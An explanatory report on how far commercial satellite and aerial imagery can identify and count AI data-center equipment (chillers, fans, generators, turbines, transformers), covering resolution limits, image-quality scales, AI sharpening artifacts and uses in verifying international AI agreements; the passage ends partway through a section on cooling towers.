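# What commercial satellite images can show of AI data-center equipment: resolution, revisit and weather limits

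## What equipment stands outside an AI data center, and what kinds of image show it?

Companies such as Vantor, Airbus and Planet collect and sell satellite photographs and radar images of the Earth. Analysts use this commercial imagery to study AI data centers, the large buildings that hold the specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. The roof hides the chips from satellite cameras, but much of the equipment that powers and cools them stands outside. The type and quantity of that equipment give a rough measure of how much computing the building can support. The reliability of this measure depends first on whether the analyst has identified the equipment correctly and counted all of it.

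### From the grid connection to the data hall

A large AI campus draws tens to hundreds of megawatts (MW), and a few are now reaching a gigawatt. The power usually comes from the grid on high-voltage lines to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. A switchyard, often next door, routes power between lines without changing the voltage. Both tend to stand in the open because high-voltage conductors need wide clearances and transformers shed heat into the air, but this varies by country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide to reading such images, notes that substations in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors. The *Methodology* for the research organization Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers describes Chinese substations as often roofed over, with only the cables emerging.

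Cables run from the substation to the data hall, either overhead or in trenches that are visible only until the builders fill them in. Smaller transformers beside the hall lower the voltage again.

Some campuses also generate their own power with turbines that burn natural gas. These gas turbines stand outdoors because they take in large volumes of air and vent hot exhaust through stacks. Other campuses buy power from a plant some distance away and have no turbines on site. Backup generators, usually diesel engines in container-like housings, start when the main supply fails. Operators set them in rows just outside the hall, where ventilation, exhaust and refueling are easier. Counting them can help estimate a site's peak demand, since their combined capacity often matches it, but Epoch AI reports that the capacity is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

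That leaves the cooling equipment as the better guide to size. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data hall leaves it as heat, and modern AI halls produce so much that the machinery for removing it spreads around the building or across the roof:

- An air-cooled chiller is a long outdoor box with rows of small fans on top that cools water by refrigeration.
- A dry cooler uses fans and a coil to cool liquid with outside air, without refrigeration.
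- A cooling tower has a few large fans and rejects heat by evaporating water.
- A rooftop unit is a packaged air-handling or cooling box mounted on the roof, directly above the space it serves.

All of these stand outdoors because they discharge heat into the open air. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, so only the cooling towers that discharge their heat are visible. A few designs have almost no visible cooling equipment. The standard Amazon Web Services building, for example, has no obvious fans outside, though Epoch AI notes that one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

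Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because no single item proves that a building is a data center. Warehouses have equally large, pale, flat roofs, and factories also have substations. A satellite image from October 2025 shows all three kinds of equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. In that image, an author writing for the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations, 12 gas turbines, rows of backup generators, and both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The author considers this mixture of cooling equipment unusual.

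### The terms that describe an image

Ground sample distance (GSD) is the distance on the ground between the centers of neighboring pixels. "30 cm imagery" has a GSD of about 30 cm. A box 3 m wide spans about ten pixels in 30 cm imagery and one pixel in 3 m imagery. Operators quote GSD at nadir, the point straight below the satellite, but satellites often look to one side. As the view slants, each pixel covers more ground and tall objects hide more of what stands behind them. The off-nadir angle measures this slant at the satellite, between straight down and the line of sight to the target. The incidence angle measures it at the target, between the vertical and the line to the satellite, and is larger because the Earth is curved.

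The sharpest image from most high-resolution satellites is panchromatic, or black and white. Color comes from separate detectors with coarser pixels. On WorldView-3, one of Vantor's satellites, the panchromatic pixels measure 31 cm and the color pixels 1.24 m, according to *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a guide from the University of Minnesota's Polar Geospatial Center. One color pixel covers as much ground as 16 panchromatic ones. A pan-sharpened image merges the two into a color image with outlines as fine as those in the panchromatic one, but the color of any small part, such as a single fan, comes partly from whatever lies around it.

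Revisit time is the interval between a satellite or constellation's chances to image the same place, ignoring cloud cover. Vantor and Airbus both advertise a day or less. Analysts can buy existing images from an archive or pay for tasking, which means ordering a new image of a chosen place. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and old images are much easier to get than new ones. How clear and sharp an image must be, and how steep its viewing angle, depends on the equipment being counted, so an image good enough to count cooling towers may be useless for counting the fans on a chiller.

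A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends out microwave pulses as it moves and records the echoes, which a computer combines into an image. SAR works at night and through cloud. Vantor sells SAR images from a partner company, Umbra, to complement its own photographs. Aerial images, taken from aircraft, are usually sharper than any satellite image, but the flight needs permission.

The table groups the main current image sources by class. The Airbus figures come from the company's *30 cm very high-resolution imagery* and its data sheet, *Optical Satellite Imagery* (2024). The figures for Planet's sharper satellites come from Planet's *Pelican Overview*, and those for its wide-area fleet come from the European Space Agency. The radar figure comes from eoPortal's *Pleiades Neo*, an older entry in a satellite encyclopedia.

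| Class | Source and operator | Finest GSD | Color GSD | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 cm | WorldView-3 (Vantor) | 31 cm | 1.24 m | PGC |
| About 30 cm | WorldView Legion, six satellites (Vantor) | 34 cm | 1.36 m | PGC |
| About 30 cm | Pléiades Neo, two satellites (Airbus) | 30 cm | 1.2 m | Airbus |
| About 50 cm | GeoEye-1, WorldView-2, WorldView-1 (Vantor) | 41, 46 and 50 cm | 1.65 m, 1.84 m, none | PGC |
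| About 50 cm | Pléiades (Airbus) | 50 cm as delivered | 2 m | Airbus |
| About 50 cm | Pelican, first generation (Planet) | 50 cm as delivered | Coarser; sharpened to 50 cm | Planet |
| About 3 m | PlanetScope SuperDoves (Planet) | 3.7 m | Same | ESA |
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 (Europe's Copernicus program), free | 10 m | Same | Federation of American Scientists |
| SAR | TerraSAR-X, TanDEM-X and PAZ (sold by Airbus) | 25 cm to 40 m resolution, by mode | None | eoPortal |
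| Aerial | Survey aircraft, such as Vexcel's | Depends on camera and flying height | Same | Epoch AI |

The class names are trade labels, and the pixels in a delivered file can be finer than what the sensor measured. Planet sells PlanetScope images as a 3 m product, although the satellites sample the ground at 3.7 m or more. Pelican's panchromatic detector has 12,288 pixels across a strip 8 km wide, or about 65 cm per pixel. Planet reaches 50 cm by combining two such detectors, offset from each other by half a pixel. Airbus's HD15 product uses an algorithm to sharpen 30 cm images. This sharpening can make a row of units look clearer, but it adds no new observation of the ground.

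Vantor, Airbus and Planet all plan sharper satellites. Vantor lists a system named Vantage for 2029, and Ex Terra's *Satellite Constellation Expansion Planned by Vantor* places it in the 20 cm class. Airbus also plans a 20 cm successor to Pléiades Neo, and Planet intends its second generation of Pelicans to reach 30 cm.

### Detecting, identifying and counting

An analyst who reports "24 chillers" makes three claims: that something is there (detection), that it is a chiller and not a generator (identification), and that there are 24 of them (counting). Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right, and each has different image requirements.

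Epoch AI's analysts examined a sharp aerial image of the OpenAI-Oracle Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and saw a row of rectangular units, each with 24 fans on top, beside a building. They compared the units with equipment they already knew and concluded that these were air-cooled chillers. Analysts at such a site count both the fans on each chiller and the chillers themselves. Epoch AI's model uses the fans to estimate the cooling capacity of one chiller and multiplies by the number of chillers, so missing a tenth of the chillers makes the estimate a tenth too low.

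Misidentifying equipment can cause far larger errors than miscounting it. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts applied their cooling-tower model to a set of fan units and got a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which give off heat without evaporating water. The units were clearly visible, and a perfect count would not have corrected the estimate. The implausible total revealed the mistake, but a smaller error of the same kind at a less familiar site might well go unnoticed.

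The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to locating data centers from scratch, because the halls can look too much like other large buildings. To find them, Epoch AI mostly starts from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

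### Who uses the images, and their place in AI agreements

Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the same approach to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and puts its capacity for AI at up to 286 MW. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, sells a data-center model that also relies on satellite images. In Memphis, opponents of the Colossus turbines commissioned a flight in the spring of 2025 that photographed 35 turbines from an aircraft, when the permits under discussion covered 15. The Federation of American Scientists maintains that purchased satellite images could have served the same purpose.

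The most demanding use of satellite images is still hypothetical. Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or supervise the development of powerful AI, and governments would want to check that others were complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate visual satellite detection as highly feasible and say it could be in place in less than a year. They also think it is unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and they expect difficulty telling data centers from other industrial buildings, where cooling equipment may be the key difference. To locate AI hardware, they would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret buildings.

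Checking a site that a government has declared is the easier task, because the location is known and inspectors can compare the equipment in an image with the declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would use satellites and aircraft for this. It says they are less precise than inspection on the ground but should catch major discrepancies. There is a precedent in nuclear safeguards. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to evaluate what states report and to plan its inspections. It also suggests that states could promise not to interfere with one another's observation, as the parties to the START nuclear treaties did.

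Undeclared sites are harder to detect, and the research literature puts the minimum detectable size lower than practitioners do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might fail below that. The Federation of American Scientists limits its guidance to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its searches may miss many data centers under 100 MW. The 10 MW figure is plausible for recognizing equipment when an analyst is already looking at the right building, but it looks optimistic for searching a whole country with commercial images.

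A government that wanted to hide a data center would also choose a location that helped conceal it. The draft treaty discusses sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter, because a smelter already has enough power for a data center and could be secretly converted into one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes two open problems, whether underwater data centers are feasible at the scale of frontier training and how detectable they would be.

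Because of these weaknesses, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give satellite images a modest role in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs, each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself. They list satellite images separately, among 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider limited in scope or open to circumvention even when states carry them out well. They still think the images could help identify suspect sites for inspectors to visit and make concealment expensive. A state that put a data center under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's employees could reveal the project.

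## How many pixels does it take to identify an object or count a row of them?

The smallest thing an analyst can see in an image may be larger or smaller than the image's GSD. A white line 5 cm wide can show up in a 30 cm image, while two gray boxes with a 20 cm gap between them merge into one. Visibility depends on the telescope's mirror, the pixels, detector noise and the contrast between an object and its surroundings.

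### The limit set by the mirror

Light spreads slightly when it enters a telescope, so even a perfect mirror turns a point on the ground into a small disc in the image. This spreading is diffraction. When two points are too close together, their discs overlap and look like one. The smallest separation at which an observer can still tell two equally bright points apart is roughly:

1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter

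Apollo Mapping, which resells satellite images, lists WorldView-3's mirror as 1.1 m across and its altitude as 617 km. ESA's *WorldView-3* profile gives the same altitude. For green light (550 nanometers), the formula gives 1.22 × 0.00000055 m × 617,000 m ÷ 1.1 m, or about 0.38 m. Two small lamps 0.31 m apart, the width of one of the satellite's panchromatic pixels, would therefore blend together.

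A panchromatic detector collects other wavelengths too. The data sheet *WorldView-4* (2020), from Maxar (now Vantor), gives a range of 450 to 800 nanometers for a retired satellite with the same mirror size and altitude. Over that range the diffraction limit rises from 0.31 m to 0.55 m. Halving the limit would take a mirror twice as wide or an orbit half as high, and large mirrors are expensive to launch. *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* (Shermeyer and Van Etten, 2018) cites an estimate of $835 million for WorldView-4, including insurance and launch.

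### Sampling, blur and noise

The pixels impose a separate limit on repeating patterns, such as a row of fans. Each pixel records the average brightness of its patch of ground, so every repeat needs at least one pixel for its bright part and one for its dark part. In practice the spacing has to be more than two pixels, a threshold called the Nyquist limit. WorldView-3's mirror can pass faint traces of stripes 31 cm apart, but its pixels cannot correctly record a spacing below 62 cm.

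Patterns finer than this may vanish, or they may appear as coarser patterns, an error called aliasing. An aliased row may look like a correctly resolved one. With 70 cm pixels, for example, a row of 24 fans 1.2 m apart could show up as a faint row of about 17.

The mirror, the detector, the satellite's motion and later processing all blur the image a little. The modulation transfer function (MTF) measures this blur as the share of a striped pattern's contrast that survives at each stripe spacing. The stripes fade from almost full contrast toward a uniform gray as they get narrower. Two images with the same GSD can therefore differ in sharpness. In *Joint Agency Commercial Imagery Evaluation (JACIE) Best Practices for Remote Sensing System*, a guide for six US agencies that use commercial images, Cantrell and Christopherson (2024) stress that GSD is only one aspect of resolution. They measure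 blur from sharp edges in the image, and in their example an infinitely thin line would appear about 1.6 pixels wide.

Sharpening an image with software can restore some of the lost contrast, but it also amplifies the noise. In one example from *Comparative Study of the Different Versions of the General Image Quality Equation* (Valenzuela and Reyes, 2019), a filter makes edges almost three times as steep and the noise six times as strong.

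An object is detectable when it changes the brightness of its pixels by clearly more than the noise, the random variation that the detector adds to each pixel. It doesn't have to fill a pixel, so even a thin line can be visible. Suppose a line 5 cm wide reflects 60% of the sunlight and the dark surface around it reflects 15%. The line covers a sixth of a 30 cm pixel and raises that pixel's average from 15% to 22.5%, easily enough to notice in a good image. But the analyst can't measure the line's width, because a line twice as wide with half the extra brightness would produce the same pixel, and can't tell one line from two thinner ones side by side. Identifying or counting objects requires an image that also records some of their shape.

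### The Johnson criteria

In the 1950s John Johnson, a US Army researcher, had observers look at military vehicles through night-vision devices and compared the results with the finest stripes they could make out under the same conditions. This gave a rule for how many line pairs, each one dark stripe and one bright stripe, must fit across an object before people can do a given task about half the time. A later version, which Leachtenauer tabulates, sets these thresholds across the object's narrowest dimension:

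- Detection, or noticing the vehicle, takes about 1 line pair.
- Recognition, or telling a tank from a truck, takes about 4.
- Identification, or naming the model, takes about 6.4.

A line pair needs at least two pixels, so Johnson's thresholds for detection, recognition and identification come to about 2, 8 and 13 pixels. Telling a chiller from a generator matches what Johnson called recognition, while identification would mean naming the chiller's model. In 30 cm imagery, a 3 m box is ten pixels across, or five line pairs, which is slightly above the recognition threshold. In 50 cm imagery it spans three line pairs, too few for recognition. In 3 m imagery it spans half a line pair, below even the detection threshold, although a bright box on dark ground might still show up as a single pale pixel.

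These thresholds are only a rough guide to data centers. A 50% success rate is poor for an analyst who has to report a number, and the identification threshold in Leachtenauer's table has a margin of ±1.5 line pairs. The criteria also describe isolated vehicles, while an analyst studying images of a data center can use the surroundings. A row of identical boxes beside a large hall, with pipes running to the building, is easier to interpret than one box alone.

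Tests of detection software have found different thresholds for different objects. *You Only Look Twice* (2018), which describes a program for finding objects in satellite images, blurred and shrank sharp aerial images of cars, then trained a separate model at each resolution. The score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cars and false alarms, was 0.92 when cars were 20 pixels long. It stayed above 0.85 down to 5 pixels and fell to 0.27 at 1 pixel. Ciolino and Maddox (2024), in *From Pixels to Planes*, ran a similar test on aircraft and concluded that detecting most of them accurately takes a GSD of 0.86 m or finer. At that GSD, a plane with a 20 m wingspan is 23 pixels wide. The two studies set their own standards of accuracy, so 5 and 23 pixels are not directly comparable. Neither figure can safely be applied to chillers, and both are for detection, the easiest of the three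 tasks.

### Rating a whole image

US intelligence agencies created the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) because they found that resolution alone was a poor predictor of what their analysts could do with an image, according to *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997). The scale runs from 0 to 9, and each level lists tasks that an analyst can perform on an image of that quality. The tactical and strategic branches of US intelligence nevertheless adopted different measures of image quality (Adelizzi and Koretsky, *Relating Strategic and Tactical Intelligence Image Quality Metrics*, 2018).

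The *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* gives decimal ratings for many civilian tasks. Several involve industrial or electrical equipment:

| Rating | Task |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | Detect large-scale ground clearing for a new facility |
| 3.3 | Count the large smokestacks or cooling towers at a major power plant |
| 3.8 | Identify a small transformer yard in a residential neighborhood |
| 5.2 | Identify large construction equipment by type |
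| 5.7 | Identify individual 55-gallon drums in an open storage facility |
| 6.4 | Identify transformers mounted on poles |
| 7.1 | Identify individual overhead utility lines in a residential neighborhood |
| 7.9 | Count the insulators on wires at a switching yard |

The cooling towers at a major power plant can be tens of meters across, so a rating of 3.3 is of little use for judging the much smaller towers beside a data hall. Context and contrast also affect the ratings. A 55-gallon drum is only about 60 cm wide, but an analyst who knows that the site stores drums can identify one from very few pixels. Painted tennis court lines and overhead utility lines are both thin, but the court lines need a rating of 5.5 and the utility lines need 7.1, probably because white paint stands out better than wire. The guide warns against reading much into differences of 0.1 or 0.2.

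The General Image Quality Equation predicts an image's rating from the properties of the sensor. Version 5, which the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released in 2015, is:

rating = 4.274 − 3.32 log(GSD) + 3.32 [1 − exp(−1.9 ÷ SDNR)] log(RER) − 2 [log(RER)]⁴ − 1.8 ÷ SDNR

GSD is in meters and the logarithms are to base 10. RER, the relative edge response, measures sharpness as the share of the change from dark to bright that takes place within one pixel of an edge. SDNR is the difference in signal between a surface that reflects 15% of the light and one that reflects 7%, divided by the noise.

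Halving the GSD adds one level to the rating. For Valenzuela and Reyes's reference sensor, which has an RER of 0.34 and an SDNR of 30, the equation gives ratings of about 5.7 at 31 cm, 5.0 at 50 cm and 2.4 at 3 m. The 3 m figure is only a rough guide, because the agency fitted the equation to images with a GSD of 1.4 m or finer. By the same calculation, counting insulators would require a GSD of about 7 cm, far finer than any commercial satellite offers. Noise matters nearly as much as pixel size. If the SDNR drops from 30 to 5, the rating falls by 0.7, so a noisy 31 cm image rates about the same as a clean 50 cm one.

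Ratings in sales brochures are not always reliable. Valenzuela and Reyes compared sensor designs from several satellite companies and found that the quoted ratings did not always match the performance they expected. Version 3 of the equation gives ratings about 0.3 higher than version 4, and version 4 overstates the benefit of sharpening. Some buyers and sellers also enter an ordinary signal-to-noise ratio in place of the SDNR, though it can be several times larger. Even a correct calculation has a standard error of about 0.3. It also assumes a standard contrast, while the contrast between a gray chiller and a gray roof may be much lower.

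### Counting a row of fans

Suppose the fans on a chiller are 1.2 m apart, center to center; actual spacings vary by model. With 30 cm pixels, each spacing spans four pixels. At 50 cm it spans 2.4, still above the Nyquist limit of two pixels per spacing. At 3 m, each pixel covers two and a half fans and the row becomes a uniform strip.

Blur makes the difference between 30 cm and 50 cm pixels much larger than these figures suggest. If the blur follows a bell curve as wide as the one in Cantrell and Christopherson's example, the fans keep nearly 60% of their contrast at 30 cm (four pixels per fan spacing) and just over 20% at 50 cm (2.4 pixels).

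| GSD | Line pairs across a 3 m box | Pixels per 1.2 m fan spacing | Fan contrast that survives blur | Predicted NIIRS rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 5 | 4 | 58% | 5.8 |
| 50 cm | 3 | 2.4 | 22% | 5.0 |
| 3 m | 0.5 | 0.4 | None | 2.4 |

At 50 cm, one fan may fall in the middle of a pixel and the next across the border between two, so some fans in a perfectly regular row stand out only about half as strongly as others. If the original difference between a fan and its casing is ten times the noise, it falls to about six times the noise at 30 cm and about twice the noise at 50 cm. For the weakest fans at 50 cm, it is close to the noise itself. An analyst might see enough texture to identify a row of fans but be unable to tell whether there are 10 or 12.

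Small changes in GSD can determine whether fans can be counted. GeoEye-1 is in the 50 cm class, but its 41 cm pixels give 2.9 pixels per fan spacing. A slanted view that widens 50 cm pixels to 60 cm gives exactly two, which is too few to count the fans. If an analyst counts 20 fans on a chiller that has 24, the capacity estimate for every chiller of that type is a sixth too low. When the analyst knows the model, dividing the unit's measured length by the manufacturer's fan spacing may work better than counting faint bumps.

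Chillers are easier to count than the fans because they are larger and usually further apart. Counting the objects in a row takes a sharper image than detecting the row. According to the NIIRS guide, an analyst can detect a string of railcars at level 3 but needs a rating of 3.7 to distinguish the individual cars.

Software can lose detail that the satellite recorded. *GeoScope* (2026) examines how vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, count objects in very large satellite images. A car 4.5 m long spans 15 pixels in a 30 cm resolution image. If the software shrinks an image 10,000 pixels wide to fit the model's input, the car ends up about two pixels long. Cropping a small part of the image and enlarging it makes the same car about 45 pixels long, which adds no information but puts the detail in a form the model can use. The number of objects in view also affects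 accuracy. One model could handle about 40 objects at once on one set of aerial images, but on another set it undercounted even when there were fewer than 40. An automated count of a large campus is therefore hard to judge without knowing how the software divided up the image.

### What pan-sharpening does to color

Color can help identify equipment, for example when one type of generator housing is green and the chillers nearby are white. But a pan-sharpened image takes its color from the coarser color pixels. On WorldView-3 these are slightly wider than the 1.2 m fan spacing in the example above, so color cannot help separate one fan from the next.

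A box 3 m wide spans little more than two color pixels, and the pixels at its edges mix its color with the ground's. If the color and panchromatic images are slightly misaligned, colored fringes can appear along the edges. Color is more reliable for larger areas, such as bare soil, a pond or the whole roof of a hall. Any fine detail useful for counting fans comes from the panchromatic image.

### "15 cm HD" and AI sharpening

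Vantor's "15 cm HD" and Airbus's HD15 are both made from 30 cm images by super-resolution, which produces finer pixels from a single coarser image. Planet's method for Pelican is different because the satellite's second detector supplies extra observations of the ground.

Maxar, which sells the sharper product, says it helps people and software find things. In a blog post, the company describes a test on about 100 square kilometers of WorldView-3 images of southern Germany. It trained one model to find solar panels in the original 30 cm images and another to find them in the 15 cm HD versions. The HD model scored more than 6% higher on an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed panels and false alarms. In a test area of 25 square kilometers, it found about 30 more panels and made 50 fewer false detections.

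Staff marked the "true" panels on the HD images and then copied the markings to the originals, which weakens the test. A panel visible only after sharpening counted against the original image, and a false panel created by the sharpening would have counted as real. The test measured how well each model agreed with a person looking at the HD image, with no independent check on the ground.

Outside evidence also supports super-resolution. Shermeyer and Van Etten used two super-resolution methods to turn 30 cm images into 15 cm ones, and detection of vehicles, boats and planes improved by 13% to 36%. Gains were smaller for coarser images. The study had no real 15 cm satellite images for comparison, so it could not show that the added detail was correct. Some of the gain may have come from enlarging the objects, as in the *GeoScope* example. *InfScene-SR* (2026) reports that software dividing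 images into regions did almost as well on AI-sharpened images (an overlap score of 0.755) as on real high-resolution ones (0.758), while ordinary enlargement scored 0.725. The error maps also showed no sign of inserted or deleted objects. Super-resolution therefore probably helps with larger features, but a whole scene could score high even if the software had added a fan to a chiller.

Many sharp images fit the same blurred one. A coarse pixel with a brightness of 100 could come from four fine pixels of 100 each, or from two of 60 and two of 140. Software that sharpens an image from 30 cm to 15 cm has to produce four values for every one the satellite measured, and it chooses them using patterns from other images. In the model that Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah examined most closely in *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling* (2026), at least 99.7% of the remaining error disappeared when they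 averaged the fine pixels back to coarse ones. Checking that a sharpened image matches the original therefore catches almost none of that error.

They also compared AI sharpening with ordinary enlargement in practical tasks. Accuracy at classifying land use changed by −1.0 to +3.1 percentage points, and detection of changes to buildings did not improve significantly. When they gave the software two images of an unchanged scene that differed only in noise or compression, sharpening made the differences 1.3 to 1.5 times larger. Someone monitoring a campus over time could therefore mistake a new detail on a roof for newly installed equipment.

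Better software cannot remove the problem entirely. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, prove that missing information in the input can cause false details, whatever model is used. They tested this on free 10 m images from Sentinel-2 that an AI model had sharpened to 2.5 m. In one example, they altered a high-resolution image to change the apparent condition of some buildings. The coarse version stayed almost the same, so no model could have used it to determine which condition was real. When they tried to remove a group of houses in the same way, they could only blur them, because the houses left a clear trace in the coarse image. So sharpening is more trustworthy for objects that the original image already records than for details near or below its resolution limit.

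False details may also be hard to spot. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artifacts, which a viewer can often recognize as errors, from plausible details that are untrue. Some quality measures largely miss the plausible ones. Under the definition in *Hallucination Score* (2025), a sharp detail that does not look out of place gets a low hallucination score whether or not it matches reality, so a neat row of 12 fans on a chiller that has 10 would probably score low.

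None of these studies tested fan counts on chillers, so the error rate is unknown. At 30 cm, fans 1.2 m apart are visible in the original image, and an HD version may make them easier to count. At 50 cm, the original keeps only about a fifth of their contrast, and the software could easily draw a regular row with the wrong number of fans. It is safer to use the HD version only to decide where to look, and to count the fans in the original panchromatic image.

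## Which equipment can be identified and counted at 30 cm and at 50 cm?

At 30 cm, an analyst can identify and count most of the large equipment outside a data center, and can sometimes count the fans on a chiller. At 50 cm, the large equipment is usually still recognizable, but the chiller fans blur into a faint texture or disappear. The table assumes a sharp image taken from almost directly overhead in clear weather. A dagger (†) marks identifications that the Federation of American Scientists reports as possible at 50 cm or finer. The other verdicts are calculated from the pixel counts.

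| Equipment | Assumed size | Pixels at 30 cm | Pixels at 50 cm | Verdict at 30 cm | Verdict at 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | 2.4 × 12 m | 8 × 40 | 5 × 24 | Identify†, count | Identify†, count if gaps are about 1 m or more |
| Fans on a chiller | 1.2 m apart | 4 per fan | 2.4 per fan | Count in a good image (disputed) | Detect as texture at best |
| Dry cooler | 2.4 × 10 m | 8 × 33 | 5 × 20 | Count, but easily mistaken for a chiller | Count if gaps are about 1 m or more; type uncertain |
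| Cooling tower | Fans 5.5 m across | 18 per fan | 11 per fan | Identify†, count towers and fans | Identify†, count towers and fans |
| Rooftop unit | 2.4 × 6 m | 8 × 20 | 5 × 12 | Count; type often uncertain | Detect; count if well spaced |
| Backup generator | 3 × 12 m | 10 × 40 | 6 × 24 | Identify†, count | Identify† mainly from position, count |
| Gas turbine | 3 × 15 m | 10 × 50 | 6 × 30 | Identify†, count | Identify†, count with care |
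| Large substation transformer | 5 × 8 m | 17 × 27 | 10 × 16 | Identify† and count if outdoors | Identify† and count if outdoors |
| Pad-mounted transformer | 2 × 2 m | 7 × 7 | 4 × 4 | Count; identify from position | Detect |
| Open cable trench | 1 m wide | 3 across | 2 across | Detect and trace | Detect if contrast is good |

The sizes are round working figures, except for the cooling-tower fan diameter, which Epoch AI gives for towers at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Real products vary. Small errors in the assumed sizes would not change most of the verdicts, but they could change the one on chiller fans. In a 50 cm image, fans 1 m apart are only two pixels apart and cannot be counted. At a spacing of 1.5 m, they are three pixels apart, and a count might just be possible.

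At 50 cm a chiller is about five pixels wide, fewer than the eight that Johnson's criteria require for recognition. The Federation of American Scientists still considers chillers identifiable at that resolution. Both can be right, because analysts at 50 cm rely heavily on the layout of the site, which Johnson's criteria do not account for. The Federation based the patterns in its guide mostly on large US sites and treats them as guidelines, so identification at 50 cm is least reliable for a design or country unfamiliar to the analyst.

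### Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers

From above, the fans on an air-cooled chiller form a grid and sometimes look like dark holes. They help identify the chiller and estimate its capacity.

The two published rules differ on whether 30 cm is sharp enough to see the fans. The Federation of American Scientists says the fans are generally distinct only in imagery sharper than 30 cm. Epoch AI says images of 30 cm or finer help to show how many fans each unit has. Current commercial satellites reach 30 cm at best, so if the Federation is right, counting fans generally requires an aircraft.

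The calculation supports Epoch AI's rule, at least for a good image, because fans 1.2 m apart keep more than half of their contrast at 30 cm. The Federation's own example also supports this. Its author tells the chillers from the cooling towers by their "many small fans" in an Airbus satellite image of xAI's Colossus site, and Airbus's sharpest satellites collect 30 cm images. But seeing that a box has many fans takes less detail than counting them, and a slanted view, haze or a more compact chiller would leave too little contrast to count them. Neither organization has published a test against known fan counts, and the two rules are not independent, because the Federation's author also annotated images for Epoch AI. A fan count from a 30 cm image is best treated as possible but unproven.

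The 24 fans on each chiller are easy to count in Epoch AI's close-up of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, but the image does not show whether they can be counted at 30 cm. It came from Vexcel, an aerial survey company, through the online marketplace SkyFi, which describes the Vexcel images it sells as aerial, with a resolution of 7.5 to 15 cm. Vexcel (2026) has flown its nationwide US program at 15 cm since 2022 and plans to start collecting at 7.5 cm across the country in January 2027. Epoch AI gives no GSD for the close-up, but 15 cm is more likely. At that GSD, each fan spacing would span eight pixels, twice as many as in the best satellite image. At 7.5 cm, it would span 16.

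The Abilene close-up shows what an analyst can count in an image taken from an aircraft over Texas. SkyFi lists Vexcel coverage in more than 40 countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan, but a government that wants to hide a campus is unlikely to permit a flight over it.

If an aerial image shows that a certain chiller has 24 fans, an analyst can work out the total number of fans in later satellite images by counting the chillers, and 50 cm resolution may be enough for that. The method fails if the operator installs a different model in the next row, so the analyst should at least check that the chillers are the same length.

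Epoch AI has also published fan counts for a site in Melbourne, Australia, where the company Firmus is fitting out a data center. The entry, in a copy of Epoch AI's dataset that Globaia (2026) made in September, describes 30 chillers with 20 fans each on the roof in October 2025, and 53 chillers by May 2026. The count may have come from aerial photographs, so it does not establish that satellites can resolve chiller fans. The entry's stated source is satellite imagery, but Epoch AI also uses that phrase for Vexcel's aerial photographs, and Vexcel covers Australia.

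Telling a dry cooler from a chiller is harder than counting fans. Both are long boxes with rows of fans on top, and the compressors that distinguish a chiller usually sit below its fans, hidden from a camera overhead. A 30 cm image shows the fans more clearly than a 50 cm image, but it still doesn't show which machine is which. Analysts need other evidence, such as a permit that names the equipment or a photograph taken from the side. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to identify the exact type of cooling.

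A correct count of chillers can also include some that are not in use. At a Microsoft and Nebius data center in New Jersey, high-resolution images showed roughly 30 chillers in April 2026, according to the dataset copied by Globaia. Several more had appeared on the ground by July, but they did not seem to be connected or running, and Epoch AI left its capacity estimate unchanged. At 30 cm, an analyst may be able to check whether a new chiller sits on a finished base in line with the others, but pipes less than half a meter wide are at most a pixel or two across, so it is hard to confirm that the chiller is connected.

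### Cooling towers and air-cooled condensers

Cooling towers are the easiest cooling equipment to count. They stand in rectangular or square clusters, and a 5.5 m round fan opening is wider than a whole chiller and spans 11 pixels even at 50 cm.

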